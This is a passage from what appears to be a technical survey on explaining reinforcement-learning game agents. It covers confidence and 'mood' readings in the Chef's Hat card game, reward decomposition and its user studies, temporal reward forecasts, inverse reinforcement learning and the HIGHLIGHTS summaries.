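Schroeter and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone that learned to find a mailbox in a 40-metre square. Near one corner, the estimated chance of success was 97% for going left and 88% for going right, towards the edge. They attribute these high figures to the simplicity of the task, but the logarithm also contributes. Working backwards from 97% and 88% gives rescaled values of about 0.87 and 0.58 times R, so the conversion removes much of the difference between the moves. In a second version of the task, the drone kept looking for new mailboxes indefinitely,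 so it is hard to say what a 95% chance of success means there.

The paper acknowledges a more serious flaw, which is that an agent that has failed to learn its task may still show high probabilities. Rescaling compares each value only with others from the same state, so the best available move ranks highest even when every move is bad. For example, if a nearly lost position has three moves worth −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, and no other values on record, then with R = 1 and b = 0.01 the best move appears as almost 100% and the middle one as 85%, and the agent would look confident to a spectator a few moves before it lost.

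In games with rewards of +1 and −1 and no discounting, a simpler solution is to convert Q into the probability of winning, (Q + 1)/2, with a draw counted as half a win. A Q-value of 0 becomes 50%, and −0.7 becomes 15%. This works only if the Q-values are accurate. The Pong values were not, since two players at +0.5 would each have a 75% chance of winning the same point.

Developers can correct for such errors using recorded matches. If the agent won 300 of 1,000 games that passed through positions with a Q-value near 0.5, the display should show 30% for that value. The correction holds only for opponents similar to those in the recorded matches, and developers have to repeat it when the agent changes. They can instead use the second method from Cruz and colleagues, with a win as the success signal. In any large game this requires a second network, but that network estimates the probability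 of winning, which is what spectators want to know.

### Chef's Hat and its learning agents

In *Moody Learners*, Barros, Tanevska and colleagues (2020) applied the confidence formula to a competitive game and added further calculations to it. They argued that confidence gives a poor picture of the whole match because it describes one action at a time, jumping from turn to turn and carrying nothing over from earlier turns. Their Moody framework converts confidence into a smoother measure, which they call the agent's mood.

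The game is Chef's Hat, a four-player card game designed for experiments with people and robots. Each player receives 17 cards and tries to be the first to get rid of them all. The cards represent pizza ingredients numbered from 1 to 11, and lower numbers are rarer. The holder of a special 11, the Golden Mozzarella, starts the first pizza. Each player then has to play a lower number than the one on the table, and at least as many copies of it as the previous player put down. For example, two 9s can follow two 10s, but a single 9 can't. A joker takes the value of the cards it accompanies, and counts as 12 when played alone.

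Players pass until the next pizza if they can't play or, as in *dou dizhu*, if they don't want to. *The Chef's Hat Game and Gym*, the documentation for the game's simulator, confirms that players may pass even when they could play. Once everyone has passed, the last player to put down cards starts a new pizza.

The finishing order determines the players' roles in the next game: Chef, Sous-Chef, Waiter and Dishwasher. Before that game, the Dishwasher gives two cards to the Chef and the Waiter gives one to the Sous-Chef. The Chef and Sous-Chef choose which cards to give back. This exchange helps the previous winner. If all four players move at random, each starts with a 25% chance of winning, but a player who has just become Chef has a 35% chance in the next game.

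The agent receives the state of the game as 28 numbers, 17 for the cards in its hand and 11 for those on the table. None of them shows how many cards the opponents still hold. If an agent has five cards left, then for the same hand and table its network gives the same output whether its closest rival has ten cards or one. A spectator would consider this difference decisive, but no account based only on the network's output can reflect it.

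The agent has 200 possible actions, each a combination of cards to put down, plus passing. Only a few are legal on any turn. The program therefore computes a mask, a list with a 1 for every legal action and a 0 for every illegal one, and applies it to the network's output so that the agent can choose only legal moves. A display should label the masked actions as illegal, because an observer might otherwise think the agent had considered and rejected them.

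The agents came from an earlier study by the same group, *Learning from Learners* (Barros, Tanevska and Sciutti, 2020), which trained agents with several algorithms, first against opponents that moved at random, then in self-play, and finally against each other. An agent received a reward of 1 for the action that won a game and −0.01 for every other action. The Moody study used two of the algorithms, deep Q-learning (DQL) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The DQL agent relied on a limited set of actions, mostly late in a game, while the PPO agent usually showed more confidence early on.

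*Learning from Learners* passed each turn's Q-values through a softmax before displaying them, so that they would read like probabilities. The results show how strongly the values favour one move over another, but not how good the position is. Two moves worth 0.9 each come out at 50% each, as do two moves worth 0.1 each.

### How a PPO agent comes to have Q-values

A DQL network outputs a Q-value for every action, so the confidence formula at least has the type of input it was designed for. Some methods, such as PPO, learn a policy without Q-values. PPO normally trains an actor, which sets the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates how good the current state is.

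*Learning from Learners* describes the actor as estimating Q-values and treats its outputs as Q-values, and the Moody framework does the same with its PPO agent. If these outputs are probabilities of choosing each action, the resulting confidence measures how strongly the agent prefers one move over the others. This confidence can be high even when the agent is about to lose, for example if it has only one legal move.

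An analyst could get real Q-values for a PPO agent from the critic. The value of a move is roughly the immediate reward plus the critic's discounted value for the agent's next turn. Three opponents move in between, so the analyst would have to average over many possible replies. Playing out the alternative moves instead would avoid relying on the critic.

### From confidence to mood, step by step

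On each of its turns, the agent's mood reading changes in five steps.

1. The program computes the agent's values for all 200 actions and removes the illegal ones.
2. It converts the value of each legal action into a confidence.
3. It adds these confidences together. Barros and colleagues take the sum as the agent's confidence that it can win from this position.
4. It converts the sum into two numbers, pleasure and arousal. These come from a psychological model that describes an experience by how pleasant and how exciting it is.
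5. It feeds the two numbers to a small network that smooths them over time. The average across this network is the mood.

The paper gives the confidence formula as ½ × log₁₀(Q/R), without the "+ 1" in Cruz and colleagues' version. This makes the result negative whenever Q is smaller than R, the maximum reward, and the program sets negative results to 0. For example, a Q-value of 0.25 with R = 1 gives −0.30, which becomes 0. Q would have to be ten times R to reach a confidence of 0.5. The paper's plots show confidence rising and falling during a game, so the program presumably included the missing 1.

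Barros and colleagues also lower R by 0.01 every turn, to account for the penalties the agent has received so far. But a Q-value covers only future rewards, and a player who wins with the next move still gets 1, whatever it has lost in penalties. With the "+ 1" restored, an unchanged Q-value of 0.25 gives 0.70 on turn 1 and 0.76 on turn 26. A small part of any rise in confidence towards the end of a game therefore comes from the turn number alone.

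Adding up the confidences of all legal moves does not give the agent's chance of winning, because it can play only one move per turn. Four poor moves with a confidence of 0.3 add up to 1.2, more than a single excellent move at 0.9. Players usually have more legal moves when their hands are full, which pushes the sum up early in the game. The sum can also make the PPO agent appear more confident when it is undecided. If its actor gives five legal moves a probability of 0.2 each, every move has a confidence of 0.65 and the sum is 3.25. If the actor gives one move 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the sum is only 0.99, less than a third as much. Taking the highest confidence, or an average weighted by how often the agent chooses each move, would avoid this problem.

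**Pleasure and arousal.** While a game is in progress, pleasure is half the confidence. Arousal starts from a neutral 0.5, and the text explains that it should go up when confidence approaches 1 and down when confidence is below 0.5. The printed formula has two cases:

- arousal = 0.5 − (C − 0.5)/0.25 if C is below 0.5
- arousal = 0.5 + (C − 0.5)/0.25 if C is 0.5 or more

Putting in numbers shows that this can't be what the researchers intended.

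| Confidence C | Pleasure | Arousal, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.000 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 2.5 |

The printed arousal formula gives values outside the range from 0 to 1, and it gives an agent with no confidence the same arousal as one that is certain to win. The two minus signs in the first case cancel out, so arousal rises where it was meant to fall. Using the second case throughout, and multiplying by 0.25 instead of dividing, would give values between 0.375 and 0.625 that move in the right direction, but this is only a guess at what the program did. Combined with the printed confidence formula, the printed arousal formula would usually leave an agent at zero pleasure and 2.5 arousal until the game ended.

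At the end of a game, the winner's pleasure and arousal are meant to be 1 and everyone else's 0. Barros and colleagues want victory to be the strongest signal the agent receives, but it will be only if the program also limits the sum of confidences to 1, which the paper doesn't mention. Without that limit, a sum of 3.25 would produce a pleasure of 1.63 in the middle of a game, well above the 1 for winning it.

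The last step smooths the pleasure and arousal values with a growing-when-required network, which adds neurons as needed. Each neuron stores one pair of values, and the network starts with two neurons. When a new pair arrives, the program finds the closest neuron and moves it and its neighbours towards the new pair. If the closest neuron is too far away and has already been used often, the program adds a new one. It also deletes neurons that have gone unused for too long. The mood is the average of the values stored in all current neurons.

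Because old neurons survive for a while, the mood changes more slowly than confidence does. However, every neuron counts equally in the average, so a value that occurred once can weigh as much as one that occurred ten times. The paper does not report the thresholds that determine how long past values affect the mood. Barros and colleagues did not compare the network with a simple average over the last few turns, which would also be smooth and which spectators would understand immediately.

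Another formula in the paper seems to contain a misprint. Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, but the printed formula multiplies them. With a reward of −0.01 and a next value of 0.5, the product is slightly negative, so good positions would pull the estimate down. The DQL agent won games, so it probably didn't learn this way. Working from the program code and checking it against the paper would be the safer way to reproduce the framework.

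### Estimating an opponent's mood

An agent in Chef's Hat can't see its opponents' cards, but the framework also gives it an estimate of their moods. After an opponent plays, the agent's program builds a possible hand for that opponent from the cards the opponent has already played, filling the remaining places with random numbers from 1 to 11. It does this 100 times, applies the agent's own network to each guessed hand, and computes a confidence for the action the opponent took. A separate smoothing network for each opponent then turns these confidence values into an estimated mood.

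The guesses could be better because they treat every number as equally likely, although low numbers are rarer in the deck. The description also includes no step for ruling out cards in the agent's own hand. An opponent's own reading adds up the confidences of all its legal moves, while the estimate uses only the move the opponent played, so the two numbers would differ even if the agent guessed every card correctly.

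### What the mood readings showed

Barros and colleagues ran three sets of games. In the first, a DQL agent, a PPO agent and two players that moved at random played a single game, which the DQL agent won with its 26th action. The DQL agent's confidence was highest near the end, and its mood rose with it. The PPO agent's estimate of the DQL agent differed, and gave no special weight to the winning move. The researchers write that the mood readings make it easier to see how each agent is doing and reveal a turnaround at around action 25. This was just before the game ended, so spectators had very little warning.

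The agents then played ten games in a row, of which the DQL agent won three and the PPO agent seven. The confidence plot was a jumble of spikes. The mood plot showed the DQL agent doing well at first and the PPO agent on a winning streak at the end, but a list of winners would have shown the same streak. The program enters the result of every game into the mood as a 1 or a 0, so the mood would follow the results even if the values computed during play were worthless.

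Only the third experiment provides measurements. Two DQL agents and two PPO agents played 100 games, and Barros and colleagues calculated the correlation between each agent's reading of itself and the others' estimates of it. A correlation of 1 means the two readings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Who estimates whom | Confidence | Mood |
|---|---|---|
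| DQL agent, the other DQL agent | 0.77 and 0.86 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| PPO agent, the other PPO agent | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| PPO agents, DQL agents | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| DQL agents, PPO agents | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

Agents of the same type agreed closely, even though they had to guess each other's cards. Agents of different types showed almost no agreement. The highest correlation between them was 0.24, which means the estimate accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the opponent's own reading. An estimated mood therefore mostly reflects what the judging agent would think of the position and the move, and is a poor guide to how an opponent with a different idea of good play rates its own chances.

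The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. Barros and colleagues call the two agents of each type "incarnations" that follow the same strategy. If they were copies of one network, the comparison mainly tests how much guessing the cards reduces accuracy. Barros and colleagues credit the smoothing network for the higher correlations of mood. Smoothing removes noise, but slowly changing readings also tend to correlate more by chance. Both readings also probably received the same signal whenever a game ended. For one of the two DQL agents, the correlation was slightly lower for mood (0.84) than for confidence (0.86).

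No human observers took part. The claim that mood is easier to understand than confidence rests on the researchers' own reading of the plots, and they knew the agents and the results.

### Explaining play in emotional terms

Barros and colleagues chose pleasure and arousal because they expected people to find this scale easy to read, and because designers of virtual characters often use it. The choice has some appeal because most spectators know what it means for a player's mood to improve over a match, and a single word can sum up many turns. Chef's Hat is also a social game, and a robot playing it will probably need some way to react to good and bad luck.

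The emotional terms, though, suggest a fuller explanation of competitive play than the calculation provides. In psychology, pleasure and arousal are separate dimensions, so a person can be calm and happy or agitated and unhappy. The Moody framework derives both from the same confidence value while a game is in progress, so an observer who compares the agent's excitement with its pleasure is comparing two forms of one number.

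In this framework, the agent's mood has no influence on its play. The program calculates the mood from the agent's values, and the agent would choose the same cards without it. Spectators will naturally use the mood to explain the agent's play, as they might say that a person "played recklessly because he was angry", but such explanations are wrong here. Barros and colleagues suggest that future agents might use their mood in choosing actions, which would allow such explanations to be correct. Until then, the mood can at most show how well the agent is doing by its own estimate.

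The same information fits into a plain sentence, such as "the agent's estimate of its chances has risen over the last five turns". Unlike "the agent's mood has improved", this makes clear whose estimate it is, and an analyst can check it against the results of similar games. The word "confidence" also needs care, because listeners will take a confidence of 0.70 to mean that the agent expects to win seven games in ten.

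A mood display can reveal hidden cards, just as a live estimate of the chance of winning can. Designers could base the visible mood only on public events, such as a finished game, but then it would explain nothing the audience had not already seen.

### Later work with the game

The group's later research moved away from explaining agents to observers and towards changing how agents behave with particular opponents. *You Were Always on My Mind* (2021) introduced COPPER, a method that helps agents adapt to opponents they meet repeatedly. In a tournament, the researchers compared 12 versions of their agents, some of which kept learning as they played.

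Barros, Yalçın and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game*, then used confidence to train the agent as well as to describe it. They included a rivalry score in the agent's reward, calculated from how similar the agent and its human opponent were, how their results compared, and the agent's average confidence over its actions. An agent that overestimates its Q-values will also appear more confident, so it may collect more reward without playing any better. Human players did take part in the study and rated the agents' social traits in questionnaires. These ratings show how people perceive an agent, but not whether they can explain or predict its play.

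The 2023 Chef's Hat Cup, a competition around the game, added a track for human players alongside the one for agents. In *Reading the Table* (2026), Gäde, Kerzel and colleagues worked on letting a humanoid robot called NICO play at a real table. They trained its vision system on 25,413 simulated images and tested it on 100 photographs taken through the robot's camera. The best version scored 0.906 on a scale where 1 means it assigned every card to the right place with no false detections, and it missed about 1.5 cards per image. The researchers expect the robot to correct many of these errors by looking repeatedly and ruling out changes that the rules don't allow.

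The robot can't yet play a full game on its own, and the paper mentions explainable AI only in passing. If the robot's developers add a display of confidence or mood, they will have to record what the camera detected as well as what the network calculated. A misread card changes the state the network receives, so a sudden drop in confidence could come from an opponent's strong move or from a card the camera missed.

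## Finding out what the agent is playing for

A confidence or mood reading shows how well an agent expects to do, but not what it expects to gain. In a presentation, Sony AI (2022) gave the example of an agent that chooses an action with a predicted value of 243.7 over one with a value of 239.3. These values determine the choice but don't show the reasons for the difference. In a racing game, the higher value might come from a faster lap, a lower risk of a crash, or both. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward, so an observer can see where the difference comes from.

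### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward from several terms, such as points for damaging the enemy and penalties for taking damage. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c, the total reward is R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), and the Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Here Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

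Suppose an agent in a strategy game can attack or defend, and has learned these values:

| Reward type | Attack | Defend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy damage | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Own safety | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Resources | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1 | +2.5 |

The agent attacks. As the last column shows, it expects attacking to do more damage and bring in slightly more resources, but to leave it somewhat less safe.

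These numbers are useful only if all the parts describe the same future play. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways of learning them. In the method they recommend, the program finds the next action with the highest total value. It then moves each part towards the reward of that type plus that type's discounted value for that next action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy if the program stores a separate value for every state and action.

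An older method called HRA calculates each part of the agent's values as if the next action will be the best one for that part alone. Suppose the agent's next choice is between an attack worth 5 in damage and −4 in safety, and a retreat worth 0 in both. It will attack, so the correct values are 5 and −4. HRA would record 5 for damage and 0 for safety, although no single move offers both. In a small test world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the gold part of its values still included gold that it could collect later.

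The third method, based on an algorithm called SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next during training, even if that action is a random exploratory move. The parts therefore describe a player that sometimes moves at random, which the finished agent usually doesn't do. This flaw affected the experiment with human observers described below.

### The fewest advantages that justify a choice

A full list of differences is hard to read when there are ten or more reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. To find this set, an analyst adds up the disadvantages, then adds up the advantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds that of the disadvantages.

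In the example above, the only disadvantage is 2 points of safety. The 4-point advantage in enemy damage outweighs this by itself, so the explanation leaves out resources. It can be as short as "the agent attacked because the extra damage it expects to do outweighs the loss of safety".

The explanation also lists the fewest disadvantages that make every listed advantage necessary. Suppose the advantages are 4, 2 and 0.5, and the disadvantages are 3 and 2. The disadvantages total 5, so it takes the first two advantages, which total 6, to outweigh them. Without the 2, only 4 would remain. Neither disadvantage exceeds 4 alone, but together they do, so the explanation lists both. If the chosen action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty.

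The result depends on how the designer divides the rewards. If enemy damage were split into damage to buildings and damage to soldiers, with a difference of +2 each, neither would exceed the 2 points of lost safety. The explanation would then need two advantages, although the agent and its choice would be the same. The short form also doesn't show how close a decision was. If attacking reduced safety by 3.9 points, the explanation would still include only enemy damage, but attacking would be ahead by only 0.6 overall. A display should therefore include the total difference as well.

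### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and, at each decision, has to attack an object in one quadrant. The agent gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent learned separate Q-values for six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and the destruction of towns or cities.

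One group saw only the game and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affected a value. The third saw reward bars, with one bar for each reward type and action, and the fourth saw both kinds of explanation.

Participants all went through the same 14 decisions by the agent. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, gave their reasons, and then saw what it did, along with the explanation their group was given. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words and rated how demanding the task had been. The researchers scored the descriptions on four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

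People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, the people who had seen reward bars also did significantly better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for saliency maps was weaker and missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086). The two explanations seemed to draw attention to different things:

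| What participants noticed | How many noticed it | How many of them had seen the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future points as well as present ones | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It plays differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

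About half of all participants saw each kind of explanation, so by chance about half of the people in each row would have seen it.

The agent overestimated future penalties because it was trained with the SARSA method. During training, it sometimes attacked its own side at random, so it learned to expect damage to friends even after attacking an enemy. The finished agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option, but the expectation remained in its values. One participant wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a future map with four friendly forts. An observer would have had little chance of discovering this without the bars.

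The scoring may have favoured the reward bars, because one of the four main ideas was that the agent maximises its score, and the bars show predicted scores. But the discovery of the misplaced fear is harder to dismiss, because people earned credit for noticing something the designers had not intended.

The prediction results were less encouraging, since no group was consistently better at guessing the agent's next move and nobody improved over the 14 decisions. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. Reward bars did seem to help in the three situations with an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless the tank was the only enemy. In one of these, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and about two thirds of those who guessed right had seen the bars. The agent had no separate reward type for enemy tanks, which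 probably explains why it ignored them.

People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, records 17 occasions on which people with both explanations ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups together. This comparison is not entirely fair, because people with both explanations could see up to four times as many rows of saliency maps as those who saw only saliency maps.

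Participants who saw only reward bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups when they justified their predictions. Many tried to predict the next set of bars instead, and chose the object they expected to have the tallest ones. For a spectator of a fast match, the harm from looking away from the game could outweigh the benefit of the explanation. The game in the experiment allowed up to eight minutes for most decisions, and it required 24 bars for only four possible actions.

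### How developers use decomposition

For developers, who can study a decision for as long as they like, reward decomposition is mainly a tool for finding faults. Juozapaitis and colleagues used it on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. Near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for the agent's choices consisted of speed and distance from the pad, rather than the danger of crashing, as one would expect. Both came from reward shaping, so the agent was mostly responding to hints that its designers had added. It landed well because those hints were good.

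*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to agents whose actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on GT Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, which outraced champion human players. The 2022 paper's experiments use tasks such as landing a spacecraft and making simulated robots walk, and none involve racing.

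When actions are continuous, an analyst has no short list of alternatives to compare, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure each component's influence. They calculate the direction in which a small change of action would raise the total Q-value fastest, then repeat the calculation without that component. The bigger the difference between the two results, the greater the component's influence. This difference is proportional to how steeply the component's own value changes with the action. A component can therefore have a high value but no influence if the agent expects to collect it whatever action it takes.

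The measure needs careful interpretation when there are few components. The slopes of all the components sum to zero at the best action, unless that action is at the limit of what the agent can do. With only two components, the slopes would be equal and opposite, and each component would receive half of the influence in every state.

In one test, a two-legged robot learned to cross rough ground. Forward progress had the most influence on its decisions except at two points, where the penalty for falling had more. One was the edge of a pit, and the other was an obstacle where the robot was stuck and stood still to avoid falling. The penalty also had the most influence early in training, when the robot hardly moved. When the researchers reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the robot made significantly more progress early on.

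Comparing predicted and actual rewards can also reveal information that the agent lacks. The spacecraft simulator gave the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the agent's input showed how long the craft had been still, so the agent couldn't predict when the reward would come. When MacGlashan and colleagues added this information, the correlation between predicted and actual landing rewards over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to almost 1. A similar check on the Chef's Hat agents might show how much they lose by not knowing how many cards their opponents hold.

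Across eight tasks, the best version that kept the components separate performed slightly better than the standard algorithm, but it trained much more slowly. On the rough-ground task, it ran 26 training steps a second, compared with 174 for the standard algorithm.

The same analysis would suit a racing agent, because its reward has several terms. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the reward balanced progress along the track, avoiding collisions, smooth steering and racing etiquette. If the agent brakes behind a rival, component values could show whether it is doing so to avoid a collision penalty or to exit the corner faster. The reward terms alone cannot show this, because, as Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains, an agent's competitive behaviour also depends on how well it can race against others and which opponents it trained with.

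In newer work, AI systems also write the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to generate reward functions from written instructions. A second model, which can interpret images, judged the results, and people also gave feedback. Some of the resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, and others drove in new ways. Decomposition would work on such agents too if their rewards have several terms, but an analyst should check when each term is awarded, because a term called "clean overtaking" might reward something else and nobody may have looked closely at the code.

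### When the only reward is for winning

The Generals.io agent's only reward depends on the result of the game, so its Q-value has a single component and cannot be decomposed. Adding rewards for castles or captured units would create more components, but the developers would have to retrain the agent, and the explanation would then describe the new agent instead of the original.

Some useful divisions leave the reward unchanged. If a game can end in a draw, an analyst can separate the reward for winning from the penalty for losing. Consider two moves in a game that pays +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting:

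| | Win | Draw | Loss | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Move B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.1 |

The agent rates the moves as equal, but most observers would call A ambitious and B safe. If a game has several ways to win, wins can be divided further. In Stratego, a player can win by capturing the flag or by leaving the opponent with no piece that can move. Separate values for these two endings would show which one the agent expects, while every win still counts as +1.

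Algorithms can also look for a way to divide the reward into components. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) say that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse, and they propose an alternative. But even a good automatic division produces components without names, so an analyst would still have to work out which events each one tracks before showing it to anyone.

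An explanation can also describe the situations the agent expects to reach, such as holding a castle in 20 turns. Saulières counts 16 works that explain decisions through expected states and 10 that use expected rewards. Such a forecast can show that the agent expects to hold the castle, but not that it chose its move in order to hold it.

### Splitting expected reward by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when rewards arrive instead of by type. They modify the agent's value estimator to predict each of the next N rewards separately. The discounted sum of these predictions, plus whatever the agent expects after step N, gives the ordinary Q-value.

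The table shows how this could help an observer. It assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards after the fourth step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the enemy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Build a new base | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.08 |

The Q-values are almost equal, but the agent predicts an immediate reward from the raid and an initial loss from the base. An observer who sees it build the base can conclude that it accepted a loss now for a larger gain later. If the gain never comes, the observer also knows which step the agent predicted wrongly.

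Such a forecast estimates the rewards the agent will receive if it keeps following its policy. The agent chooses again at every step, so it may not have a plan. The forecast also doesn't show how the agent will get those rewards. A predicted reward of 2 at step 3 could come from a fight, a trade or an opponent's mistake.

Averages also hide uncertainty. An expected reward of 0.5 might mean a certain half point or an even chance of a full point. Towers and colleagues write that their method can also estimate the agent's confidence of receiving a reward. This is simple if rewards can only be 0 or 1, because the expected reward then equals the probability of receiving a reward of 1.

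For an agent rewarded only at the end of a game, the forecast shows when the agent expects to win or lose. A value of 0 at some step can mean that the game will probably continue or that a win and a loss are equally likely, so wins and losses need separate forecasts. In a game as long as Generals.io, a forecast of the next 50 turns would be close to 0 for most of the match and informative only near the end.

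### Inferring the reward from play alone

Observers who have only recordings can try to infer which rewards would make the agent's behaviour sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The basic difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same play. If the reward were always zero, for example, every action would be equally good, so any behaviour would fit. Doubling all the rewards also wouldn't change the best policy.

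More plausible alternatives can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose one Generals.io agent is rewarded only for winning. A second also gains 0.1 for each castle it takes, and loses 0.1 for each castle it loses and each one it still holds at the end. Without discounting, the extra rewards from any point onwards add up to −0.1 times the number of castles the agent holds at that point, whatever it does next. The two agents should therefore rank moves identically, so no amount of footage could show which one received points for castles.

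Mixed strategies create another problem, because a player's mix at equilibrium depends on the opponent's payoffs. In the earlier game between Row and Column, Row played A 40% of the time. Suppose A gave Row 3 against Left and 0 against Right, instead of 2 and −1. Row would still play A 40% of the time, but Column would play Left 20% of the time instead of 40%. An analyst who wants to know how much Row gains from A would have to study Column's play.

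An agent may also make a move to deny its opponent something. It might take a castle to gain the units the castle will produce, or to keep the opponent from getting them. In a two-player zero-sum game, both reasons serve the same final reward, but they lead to different predictions about which castles the agent will take. An analyst with access to the agent's value estimates could compare three otherwise identical positions, in which the castle belongs to the agent, to nobody or to the opponent. If the agent's estimated chance of winning is 60%, 55% and 40% respectively, most of the castle's importance lies in keeping it from the opponent. The comparison is rough, because either player could still take a neutral castle later.

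With more than two players, hurting a rival and helping oneself can be separate goals. Consider an agent in a four-player game that has to choose between two moves:

| | Agent wins | Strongest rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Move X | 30% | 50% |
| Move Y | 28% | 20% |

Suppose option X gives an agent a 0.30 chance of winning and a particular rival a 0.50 chance, while option Y gives them chances of 0.28 and 0.20. An agent that gets one point for winning and nothing else should choose X. If it also loses w points whenever that rival wins, X is worth 0.30 − 0.50w and Y is worth 0.28 − 0.20w, so it should choose Y if w is greater than about 0.07. Repeatedly choosing Y would therefore be evidence that the agent is playing partly to stop this rival from winning, provided that its estimates of the chances are accurate. Repeatedly choosing X would show only that w is small or zero. An analyst who can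 run a copy of the agent could set up many positions like this one, whereas recordings may not contain any.

### When it makes sense to speak of a motive

Knowing which rewards a designer chose is not enough to explain why an agent acted as it did at a particular moment. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* reports that GT Sophy's developers added penalties for tyre wear and fuel use. A commentator who says the agent is driving gently to save its tyres may only be repeating what the developers put into the reward. The agent might be driving gently at that moment to avoid a collision, and would have done the same on fresh tyres.

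An analyst who claims a motive for a choice should show that the choice depended on that motive. In the example of attacking or defending, attacking is ahead by 2.5 points. Without the difference in enemy damage, it would be behind by 1.5, so enemy damage is a motive for the attack. Without the difference in resources, it would still be ahead by 2, so resources are not needed to explain the choice, even though the agent receives rewards for them. This test applies only to the agent as it is. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights of the components doesn't show what an agent would do if retrained with those weights.

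An agent's expectations can explain its choices even when they are wrong. The tank that expected to damage its friends was wrong about its own future play, but if that expectation changed which enemy it attacked, it was part of the explanation. The analyst should then report both that the agent chose the move to avoid this damage and that the damage was unlikely. Comparing the agent's predictions with the rewards it collects would reveal such errors.

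An analyst who infers a motive from recordings alone should say which alternatives the evidence has ruled out. A motive can't be more specific than the agent's reward and information allow. During GT Sophy's development, the agent could detect that it had touched another car, but not who was to blame. If it backed off from a risky pass, its value estimates might show that it was avoiding contact, but not that it was trying to be fair.

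## Describing what the agent tends to do over many matches

An agent's motive can explain a single choice, but to predict what the agent will do next time, an observer also needs to know its tendencies, which become visible only over more matches than most people have time to watch. Analysts can spare observers from watching every match by picking out a few scenes, searching the logs for rules, compressing matches into short sequences of moves, or asking a language model for a summary, though each of these methods can suggest a habit that the agent doesn't have.

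### Choosing a few scenes to stand for thousands

HIGHLIGHTS, the program that supplied the ready-made video summaries in the comparison with ASQ-IT, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the best Q-value in that state minus the worst. If the agent expects 0.6 from its best move and −0.2 from its worst, the state scores 0.8. If its moves are all worth between 0.5 and 0.6, the state scores only 0.1.

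In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran an agent through 50 games and kept five scenes, replacing the lowest-scoring one whenever it found a better one. Each scene lasted 40 steps, with 29 before the important state and 10 after it. Because the most important states often look alike, they also built a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that scene only if the new state scores higher. A less important scene can therefore stay in the summary if it is different enough from the others.

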